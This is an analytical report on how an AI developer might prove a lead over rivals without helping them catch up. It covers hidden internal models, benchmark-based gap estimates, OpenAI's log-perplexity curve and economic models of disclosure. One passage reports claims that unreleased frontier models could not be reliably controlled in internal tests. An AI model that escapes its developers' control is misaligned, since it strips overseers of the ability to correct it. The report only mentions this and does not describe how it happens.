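# Proving a Lead in AI Without Helping Rivals Catch Up

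## Why an AI developer might want to prove it is ahead

One AI developer leads another when it already has a capability that the other would need more time to reach. The developers may be companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or states, such as the United States and China. A leader sometimes wants others to believe in its lead. It may hope that rivals will stop racing or accept a bargain, or it may want to show that it can slow down without being overtaken. But the most convincing evidence of a lead tends to help rivals close it. A company could end all doubt by giving rivals its best model, which would also end its lead. If it only said that it was ahead, a sensible rival would have little reason to believe it.

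A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a simplified account of how developers make one. They build a very large computer and use it to train a model to predict a huge body of data. Then they use further techniques, such as rewarding the model for completing tasks, to draw out its abilities. Training compute is the amount of calculation this process takes. Training produces a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Developers also hold algorithmic secrets, unpublished knowledge of how to train or run a better model.

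Some of these assets are easier to lose to rivals than others. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the US and China, calls access to advanced chips the most important ingredient in AI development. A data centre full of chips is too large to steal unnoticed, but model weights are a file that can be copied, and an algorithmic secret may be short enough to pass on in conversation.

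### The frontier that outsiders cannot see

A developer's best model is often unavailable to the public. Delaney and Acharya (2025) observed in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside their companies before release. Developers spend part of that time testing and refining the models, but they also have a commercial reason to wait. Once a model can do the work of engineers and researchers, selling access to it gives rivals the same tool that speeds up the developer's own research.

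Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* gives two examples of how long companies have kept models private: OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months. Redwood thinks that competition has since pushed companies to release sooner, but there were several counterexamples in 2026. In April, Anthropic refused to release its Mythos model to the public until it had safeguards against the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release. Anthropic said that it routinely trains exploratory models of this kind,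 and that this one was a smaller improvement than Mythos had been. Outsiders have to take the company's word for how large an improvement an unreleased model is.

A further report from Axios, in November 2026, made the gap between internal and public models a political issue. Its sources were more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Business Today's account of the report, the unreleased models at both companies are far more capable than the public ones, and researchers have not found reliable ways to control them in internal tests. Yeni Safak adds that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether to continue training new ones. According to the report, an Anthropic mathematician had also used an unreleased Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped to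 prove hundreds of other mathematical statements.

So outsiders have good reason to think that the true frontier is well beyond the public one, but they don't know how far. "Far more capable" doesn't specify a lead in months, and outsiders can't tell from the accounts which of the two companies is ahead. The proofs are stronger evidence than the testimony because mathematicians can check them, but a proof shows only that some model can do something, not how soon a rival's model will do it.

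The companies are in much the same position with respect to each other. Fortune (2026) reported in March on a leaked draft announcement in which Anthropic described Mythos as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Twelve days later, Axios reported that OpenAI was finalizing a similar model. Mythos may still have been the better model, but Anthropic's drafters could compare it only with the models they knew about.

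### What a leader gains by showing its lead

The most direct reason to prove a lead is to discourage rivals. Delaney and Acharya wrote in 2025 that the cost of a frontier training run was already approaching $1 billion, and a company that expects to come second might spend the money elsewhere, or at least take more care. Anthropic says that in a neck-and-neck race, companies feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A larger lead might relieve that pressure. But this argument is about the actual lead, and leaves open how a rival would behave once it sees that it is behind. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who responded to Mythos by likening China to a swordsman facing an automatic Gatling gun. The analyst had clearly noticed the lead but did not suggest giving up.

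A lead can also help in negotiations, but only to the extent that the other side believes in it. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and holds that talks with China on AI safety have the best prospects when the American lead is large. A government that thinks it is two months behind has little reason to make concessions it might make if it thought it was eighteen months behind. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI development, recommends a similar disclosure for a different purpose. States would exchange information about their data centres and internal AI capabilities to build trust and to help each judge whether the other is approaching dangerous systems, which would be useful even if neither were ahead.

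A lead also gives a developer room to slow down. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers the case where Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model able to replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic commits in that case to delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The policy also concedes that in many cases the company will lack the information to tell whether the condition holds.

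Under such a rule, a developer that cannot confirm its lead might not delay at all, though the policy leaves Anthropic free to be cautious for other reasons. Evidence therefore has to pass in both directions, because the leader can't know that it has time to spare without knowing something about the laggard.

A leader that wants to slow down also has to persuade its own side. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for pacing, or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He thinks companies could do this together without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead. The newsletter writer Alberto says in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins". A president who thinks this way would presumably want strong evidence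 of a comfortable lead before letting anyone slow down.

The last motive is money and political support. In September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and were trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. Anthropic's case for tighter controls on chip exports also depends on there being a lead worth protecting. This motive makes the others harder to act on, because listeners know that a company raising money gains from looking strong whether or not it is. Alberto notes that some readers took Amodei's essay for marketing ahead of the share sale.

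### Why it might rather keep quiet

Being seen to lead has drawbacks even for a developer with good motives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that a company in front can do more to pull others toward safer practices, but that being in front also accelerates the whole field. There are also three more specific dangers.

One risk is that rivals will use the evidence of a lead to imitate the leader. In the essay mentioned above, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models from GPT-3.5 onward. Log-perplexity is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, so lower is better. It was about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, companies usually guard such figures as trade secrets.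 Pachocki admitted that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that shared safety measures were worth this disadvantage. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thanked the company for accepting a real disadvantage. A rival probably couldn't learn from the numbers how to build such a model, but it would learn that a given level is reachable and roughly which abilities come with it, which would help it decide where to spend its research budget. A rival that can query the model gains more, because it can train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation.

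Companies have weighed this differently. In the spring of 2026, when OpenAI was using an internal model to solve open mathematical problems in public, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #162* that Anthropic had so far chosen not to join in, and that mathematics was a relative weak point for Anthropic. Outsiders could not tell how much of Anthropic's silence was due to discretion rather than weakness.

A demonstration can encourage theft even if it reveals no technical details, because a thief only needs to learn that there is something worth stealing. Delaney and Acharya point out that a state wanting to jump to the frontier would have to steal internal models, since the frontier has moved on by the time a model is public. They also note that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI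 Research* (2026) says that corporate security is unlikely to withstand well-resourced states.

The remaining danger is preventive action, in which a laggard sabotages or attacks the leader because it fears what the leader will soon be able to do. Patell and Guest (2026) stress in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a perceived threat is enough to cause this fear, even if the capability turns out to be impossible. A demonstration that revealed only the lead would give an imitator very little to work with, but it would not calm a frightened government, because the government fears the lead itself.

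### Who has to believe it

So far, this report has used "rivals" for several kinds of listener, who differ in what they can check and what they would do with the answer.

A rival company employs people who can interpret technical evidence, such as a log-perplexity figure, that means nothing to most investors. The same expertise makes them the people best able to use a stray detail to build a better model.

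A rival state may employ such people too, but it has less reason to trust a foreign company, or an evaluator working under a foreign government's laws. It may not even see the company as separate from its government, and its military may read messages the company meant for another company. Patell and Guest cite research on AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, that found Chinese military researchers treated the firm's capabilities as an extension of American state power. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, as Alberto quotes it, similarly described Amodei's call for pacing as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve Washington's dominance.

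A developer's own government can see more than the public, because it can keep what it sees confidential. But *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), on the government institutes that test AI models, warns that every additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and that leaked weights or other crucial intellectual property would let competing states catch up faster. Independent evaluators are in a similar position. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) records that, for its first Frontier Risk Report, the evaluation group had access that the public lacked to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

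The public and its representatives mostly have to rely on testimony and visible results, and may draw a different conclusion from them. The reactions to Axios's November report collected in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* were about danger, and hardly anyone seems to have taken the news of powerful hidden models as good news about who was winning. Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called delay until the next year indefensible.

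### Developer A and developer B

In a simple example, developer A believes it is nine months ahead of developer B, meaning that B, knowing what it knows today, would need nine months to match A's best internal model. For scale, Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Nine months is a substantial lead, though shorter than the one Anthropic hopes for. A wants to convince B that the lead is nine months without shortening it to six in the process.

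Suppose A shows B a great deal. B is fully persuaded, but its engineers also learn enough to save three months of work. That cuts A's lead from nine months to six, so the demonstration has made the claim A set out to prove false. If A then spends eight months on safety work, still counting on nine, B will catch up two months before A finishes. Now suppose A shows almost nothing. A keeps its nine-month lead, but B thinks the gap is more like two months and races as hard as ever, so A has gained nothing from the demonstration.

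A may also be wrong about being ahead. B may have an internal model of its own, as OpenAI did while Anthropic was drafting its announcement of Mythos. In that case, B learns from A's demonstration exactly how advanced A is, and A learns nothing in return.

States face the same problem in arms control, where they must show that they are keeping an agreement without exposing their secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that it has historically been politically crucial for verification to avoid leaks that create serious security risks. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), on a possible race to superintelligence, says that a state may prefer an arms race to inspections that expose too much, but that fairly modest precautions would probably keep the exposure small. Proving a lead is in one respect harder than proving compliance, because what the developer must prove is so closely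 tied to what it must keep secret.

Any method A uses must therefore convince B, even though B knows that A wants to be believed. It must also reveal almost nothing, beyond the fact of the lead, that would shorten B's own nine months.

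## What a lead is and how it can be measured

Saying that developer A has a nine-month lead over developer B is a prediction that B would need nine months to match what A can do now. Nobody can observe this catch-up time in advance, but people often treat something they can observe, such as test scores, stocks of chips or release dates, as if it were the lead.

Test scores can be a very misleading measure of a lead. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the top Chinese models just 3% behind their American rivals in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. The test was LiveBench, a collection of questions and puzzles, on which DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. But that 2.3-point gap could represent two weeks of progress or a year. If a test is easy for both models, their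 scores will be close however much the models differ in ability. Converting points into months requires knowing how fast scores rise. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, found that the best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 8 points is worth about seven months.

Computing power is a worse measure of a lead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts America's AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, yet the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months ago. Chips are an input, though they affect how the lead changes, since a laggard with few of them may need longer to repeat a step than the leader took. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, complains that people in American debates treat China's talent, electricity and data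 as signs that it is catching up, when these are resources rather than capabilities. Qian also asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

Release dates are unreliable too, because companies hold their models back for different lengths of time. A developer that releases first may just have spent less time testing.

### Cases where the definition is hard to apply

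A developer can be ahead in one skill and behind in another. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released a model called Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (programming the part of a website or app that users see). A week later, the British and American government institutes that test AI models placed K3 significantly below the latest American models in cybersecurity (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself chose to publish.

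The American institute, CAISI (2026), had found a similar pattern in another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a test of translating programs between programming languages, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

Suppose developer A is nine months ahead of developer B in mathematics and three months behind in coding. Giving the two skills equal weight makes A three months ahead overall, but A does not have a three-month lead in either skill. It would be better to state a separate lead for each capability. If coding is the skill that speeds up AI research, B may be in the stronger position even though A has the better average. A developer that wants rivals to believe it is ahead should name the capability, because "we are ahead" is too vague to check.

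Spending also makes a lead harder to measure, because many models do better when they work longer on a task, which costs more. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gained 23 points on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index between its low and maximum effort settings, while the cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. If A beats B only because A spends ten times as much on each task, B may be able to match A by running its existing model for longer. B's catch-up time is then the time it needs to find the computing power. That could be an afternoon for a rich company or a year for a state that can't buy enough advanced chips. In the state's case, A's lead would be real, but it would be a lead in chips. Testers can separate the effects of a better model and higher spending by giving every model the same budget, as CAISI did,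 or by comparing scores at several levels of spending.

A leader may also be improving more slowly than those behind it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox. Mozilla used data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans. It estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones, but found that the task length open models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models.

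These figures can be turned into a catch-up time. If open models were where closed ones had been 4.4 months earlier, they were 0.8 of a doubling behind (4.4 ÷ 5.5). At their own faster rate, they would reach the closed models' level at that point in about 3.1 months (0.8 × 3.9), which is the lead measured as catch-up time. Overtaking the closed models would take nearly eleven months if both trends held, because the closed models would keep improving too.

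The same arithmetic applies to nearly every published estimate of an AI lead. These estimates measure how long ago the leader was at the laggard's current level. That equals the time the laggard will need to reach the leader's current level only if the laggard advances at the leader's old pace.

### How far apart the released models are

CAISI's estimate is that DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026, was about eight months behind the American frontier. Its method comes from the marking of exams and goes by the name of item response theory. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each question j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of getting the question right is

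p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI fitted the ability and difficulty numbers to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five fields. On its scale, an extra 200 points of ability triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and GPT-5.5 about 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were more than twelve times as high. The American model closest in ability to DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

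Epoch AI compared open models with closed ones, which overlaps with the comparison between China and America because many of the best open models are Chinese. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was the four months given earlier. This test favours the open models, since Epoch counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in as few as 5% of statistical resamples. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. The average gap in points was 8, which is equivalent to the seven months of progress calculated above. The same dataset therefore supports a lead of four, six or seven months, depending on how the gap is measured.

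In an older analysis by Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of Epoch's index since 2023 had come from the United States, and Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average. For cybersecurity, Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* the UK institute's finding that the best open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

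| Estimate | What it compares | Date of the data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, general index | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier, five fields | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| UK AISI, quoted by Clark | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
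| Mozilla, reported by Tom's Hardware | Open and closed models, length of task | To September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| 80,000 Hours | Chinese and US models, dozens of tests | December 2026 | About 6.5 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Developers can train, deliberately or not, on public questions. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. V4 Pro looked about two months behind American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but about eight months behind on CAISI's suite, which included unpublished questions. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved 60% of the weight in its index to tests with private questions or hidden answers. The gap between the top model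 and the strongest open contender grew from 3 points to 12, though the firm had also given more weight to practical tasks, so secrecy may not explain all of the increase. Moonshot had not yet published the weights of that contender, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the best model that people could already download was 26 points behind.

The gap may have grown since. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November that tighter American rules on renting out chips, together with stronger defences against distillation, could put Chinese models up to nine months behind. The nine-month figure is a forecast, but the same article cites an Epoch estimate that GLM 5.3, a recent Chinese model, is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. It seems reasonable to put the best released Chinese models six to nine months behind the best released American ones at the end of 2026. Bloomberg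 Intelligence's 3% figure from early October is compatible with that range because it doesn't measure time.

### What released models leave out

All these estimates compare models that somebody outside the company could test. CAISI plotted only publicly released models, and Epoch warns that its figure may be too low because leading closed developers don't always release their best ones.

The size of the error is the difference between how long each side waits before releasing a model. If the leader waits longer, its true lead is larger than the measured gap. Suppose the leader waits seven months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and the laggard waits one. If their released models look four months apart, the developers are ten months apart. If the laggard waits longer, the true gap is smaller than the measured one, and a laggard with a good enough hidden model may be ahead. Outsiders seldom know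 either waiting time, and a six-month error would be larger than several of the gaps in the table.

Past catch-up times may also be a poor guide to how quickly rivals could match a hidden model. Chinese developers closed earlier gaps while they could use American chips and query American products, and 80,000 Hours argues that they could not have kept up without this help. They would get less of it with a model that no outsider can query.

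### OpenAI's pretraining scores

A developer can avoid some of this by publishing measurements of models it hasn't released. OpenAI did so in Pachocki's essay of 22 November 2026, which includes a log-perplexity curve that extends to an internal model beyond GPT-6.2.

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it gives a probability to every token that might come next. To find the log-perplexity L on a test text of N tokens, one takes the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

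L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | all the tokens before it)

Perplexity is e^L. A model that gave the right tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80% would have a log-perplexity of about 0.77. A model that gave every right token a probability of 100% would score 0.

According to OpenAI, GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, scored about 0.99. GPT-4, which could also make good use of step-by-step reasoning, scored 0.91. What Pachocki calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared at scores below 0.8. These include the mathematical results mentioned earlier, at 0.76.

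Assuming natural logarithms, GPT-4's perplexity was about 2.48, and that of the newer model at 0.76 was about 2.14. GPT-4's uncertainty about the next token was roughly that of a choice among two and a half equally likely options. The typical (geometric mean) probability it gave to the right token was 40%, compared with 47% for the newer model. This difference is surprisingly small, given that GPT-4 was a 2023 chatbot and the newer model solves problems mathematicians could not. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more abilities to appear between about 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be, which is part of his case for common limits on development.

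The test text was OpenAI's own internal code, which was a sensible choice. Hindustan Times describes the code as a fixed snapshot that OpenAI keeps out of training, so the models can't have memorised it. Pachocki says the company relies on these numbers most. But the public can't see the code or run the unreleased models on it, so it has to take the curve on trust. A developer that wanted to convince a suspicious rival would need a way to prove a model's score while keeping the weights hidden.

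Even unverified, the curve helps competitors judge where OpenAI stands, as Pachocki conceded. It shows steep improvement during 2026, which OpenAI attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. OpenAI adds, however, that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

One competitor could place itself on the curve. Mowshowitz quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reporting that a model called MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on the same test, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. (A base model has been pretrained but not trained further.) Suleyman could call the two companies' numbers directly comparable because Microsoft had used OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission, and MAI-2 Base happened to have the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.

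This comes close to measuring a lead in time. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public in mid-July, so if MAI-2 Base was new in November, Microsoft's pretraining was at least four months behind OpenAI's. The gap was probably longer, since OpenAI must have had the base model before July. Microsoft's figure shows that somebody outside OpenAI has run the test, but it is a score for Microsoft's model only, so it doesn't confirm OpenAI's 0.76.

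### Whether such scores can be compared

Other companies use different tokenizers, and this alone can change the result. Imagine that two equally good models read the same 1,000 bytes of code, and that the logarithms in the formula add up to 200 for each. If one tokenizer cuts the text into 250 tokens, the first model's log-perplexity is 0.80. If the other makes 200 larger tokens, the second model scores 1.00 and looks much worse. Suleyman's remedy is to report bits per byte, which divides the total error by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens:

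bits per byte = (L ÷ ln 2) × (tokens ÷ bytes)

Both imaginary models come out at about 0.29. The problem could even affect OpenAI's own curve. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the curve may not correct for the company's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Bits per byte doesn't correct for differences in training data. A model trained on more code will predict code better, but may be no better at biology. Pachocki gives the example of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on such different material that we can learn little about their general ability from their scores on code. He thinks developers can find ways to compare base models if they make transparency a goal. Suleyman also wants other test sets, and called Microsoft's access to OpenAI's a special case. The companies would need texts that none of them had trained on, and each would have to believe the others when they said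 they hadn't.

A more serious objection is that log-perplexity misses improvements made after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's curve, although almost three years separate them. On Epoch's index, GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5.2 about 154, a difference equal to two years' progress at the recent rate. Nearly all of that improvement came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length. Pachocki accepts that such reasoning raises capabilities drastically without lowering perplexity. Later training is also a larger part of the work than it used to be. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of the computing power used by OpenAI and Anthropic would fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026.

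OpenAI answers that pretraining creates the latent abilities that later training draws out, so surprises come from progress in pretraining. Mowshowitz agrees that pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, but doubts that the lower score can be credited with the jump in mathematics, since everything else was improving at the same time. The objection seems to me to rule out using log-perplexity alone to prove a lead, because two developers with the same score could be many months apart in what their finished models can do.

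The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Even with a perfectly measured curve, it would be hard to convert a gap in scores into a gap in time. No model can reach a log-perplexity of 0, because some of the next tokens in any text are unpredictable, and nobody knows how low a score is possible. Pachocki expects that as models approach the lowest possible score, smaller and smaller improvements will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. A rival 0.05 behind might be a few months behind at one point on the curve and much further behind at another.

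Mowshowitz argues that developers should publish anyway, because at first how each company's own models change over time matters more than comparisons between companies. That is a good reply if the purpose is to see whether AI progress is accelerating, but proving a lead requires comparing companies. Anthropic, whose figures would be the most interesting to compare with OpenAI's, had not published any. According to Mowshowitz, securities law may be one reason, since the company's recent share sale left it in a quiet period until 14 December.

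## What makes a claimed lead believable

Developer A has three ways to convince developer B that it is nine months ahead. It can say so, it can do something that a weaker developer would lose too much by doing, or it can show evidence. Economists call these cheap talk, costly signals and verifiable disclosure.

Cheap talk is a claim that is equally easy to make whether it is true or false. For example, Anthropic's leaked draft called Mythos far ahead of every other model in cyber capabilities, but a company with an ordinary model could have made the same claim.

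A costly signal is an act that would hurt a weak party too much for it to imitate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promises to delay development under certain conditions if the company has a significant lead. Keeping that promise, unlike making it, would be a costly signal. A developer with a twelve-month lead could stop work for three months and still be nine months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall behind. B could infer from such a pause that A believes its lead is longer than three months. But B would first have to be sure that A had stopped, and that it hadn't done so for some other reason, such as a shortage of chips.

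Verifiable disclosure is evidence that a developer can withhold but not fake. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis by an unreleased Claude comes close to this. Anthropic could have kept the proof to itself, but could not have passed off a wrong one for long. Mathematicians still have to trust the company about how much help the model had. Whether evidence counts as verifiable disclosure depends on who can check it. OpenAI's log-perplexity figure of 0.76 would qualify if outsiders could run the model on the test text. Since they can't, it is closer to cheap talk, though OpenAI has a reputation to lose.

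### Why rivals don't take each other's word

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments fight when a deal beforehand would spare both sides the cost. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and a war would give the winner the whole sum but cost each side $20. If both think the war would be a coin toss, each expects $30 from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If each is certain of winning, each expects $80, and no split can give both that much.

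Rational leaders with the same information should agree about who would win a war. In Fearon's account, they disagree because each has private information, such as the quality of their own troops. Each side has reasons to mislead the other instead of sharing what it knows, because it wants a good deal as well as peace. A state may exaggerate its strength to deter a challenge or win concessions. It may also hide its strength, because revealing it would spoil a surprise attack, help the enemy prepare or make the state look like the aggressor.

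Fearon uses a simple model to show why announcements that a developer loses nothing by making then fail. Applied to the two developers, suppose B eased off whenever A announced a long lead. A would then announce a long lead whether or not it had one, and B, knowing this, would learn nothing from the announcement. Fearon allows for exceptions, notably when the parties deal with each other often enough to build a reputation. AI companies announce models every few months, and rivals can check their claims against the products. But rivals can't check claims in this way when they concern an internal model that is never released.

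Costly signals can be convincing when words are not, but only if they involve a real sacrifice or risk for the sender. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilizing troops and making public threats that would embarrass a leader who backed down. The most informative signals tend to be dangerous, because a state proves its resolve by running a risk of war that a less determined state would avoid.

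Disclosing evidence of an advantage can reduce that advantage. Before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan could not prove that its army was good just by saying so, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* describes a similar conflict for developers that want to show their AI is harmless, because disclosing the necessary information may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property.

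Even perfect evidence would solve only part of Fearon's problem. He also describes commitment problems, in which a bargain fails because one side would later have reason to break it. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both explanations to a race for superintelligence and treats commitment problems as the bigger danger. B might be fully convinced that A is nine months ahead and still doubt that A would honour a deal once its lead was unassailable.

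### Why silence can give a developer away

If A can prove its lead, B can learn something even when A shows nothing. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains this with a seller of apples. Buyers know a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and that the seller cannot lie about the number but may leave it off the label. If the seller labels the box "at least six", buyers should conclude it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the label gives no number, they should conclude the box is empty.

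The same reasoning applies to a lead in AI if six things are true:

1. A knows how large its lead is.
2. A can prove its true lead, and cannot prove a larger one.
3. Proof costs A nothing.
4. B knows that A has the evidence and could show it.
5. A always wants B to believe in a larger lead.
6. B thinks about why A might be silent, and A expects this.

Suppose B initially thinks that A's lead could be anything from 0 to 12 months, with every value equally likely. If no developer in A's position ever proved anything, B would assume a lead of 6 months, the average. But then any developer with more than 6 months would do better to prove it. Knowing this, B would take silence to mean a lead below 6 months, or 3 on average. Developers with leads between 3 and 6 months would now want to prove them too, which would bring the average for silence down to 1.5. After ten rounds of this, the only silent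 developers would be those with leads of less than nine hours. B can reason through these rounds in advance and treat silence as an admission that there is no lead. Economists call this unravelling.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but not misstate them. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman leaves out is bad, so the salesman does best by revealing everything relevant. In another version, the buyer has time for only some of the facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. A reader who knows how many tests a developer ran can sensibly interpret the benchmarks it chose to report in the same way.

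The claim must also be checkable. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, where it isn't clear what "best" means. "We lead in AI" is unclear in the same way, while a score on a named test, at a stated cost per task, is more like the diamond's weight.

### When proof costs part of the lead

In practice, managers often keep information about their firms to themselves. The accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia offered an explanation in 1983, and *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) sets it out step by step. In his model, a manager knows something about a firm's value, and traders price the firm according to what they believe it is worth. Disclosing the information lowers the firm's value by a fixed amount, for instance because competitors can use it. The manager therefore discloses only news that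 is good enough to justify the cost. When the manager says nothing, traders can't tell whether the news is bad or merely not good enough to disclose. Verrecchia proved that for any positive cost there is exactly one threshold above which managers disclose, and that this threshold rises with the cost. If disclosure is free, managers disclose everything, as Grossman and Milgrom found.

For an AI developer, the cost is leakage, the time that a demonstration saves its rivals. Suppose again that A's lead L is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 months, that proving it costs c months, and that A wants B to believe in as large a remaining lead as possible. If A proves its lead, B believes in L − c months. If every developer with a lead below some threshold t stays silent, B takes silence to mean t/2 months, the average for that group. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well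 either way:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If proving a lead shortens it by 2 months, only developers with leads above 4 months prove them, and B assumes that a silent developer has a lead of 2 months. A developer with a lead of 10 months proves it and has 8 left. A developer with a lead of 3 months stays silent, because proof would leave it with 1 month, while B will assume a lead of 2 months if it stays silent.

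| Cost of proof (c) | Leads that developers prove | Share of developers that prove | What B takes silence to mean | Average lead lost to proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | All | 100% | No lead | 0 |
| 2 months | Above 4 months | 67% | 2 months | 1.3 months |
| 4 months | Above 8 months | 33% | 4 months | 1.3 months |
| 6 months | None | 0% | 6 months | 0 |

If proving a lead shortens it by 6 months, even a developer with a 12-month lead gains nothing by proving it, and B learns nothing from silence. This happens because the example caps the lead at 12 months. Verrecchia's model has no upper limit on how good the news can be, so some managers disclose however high the cost.

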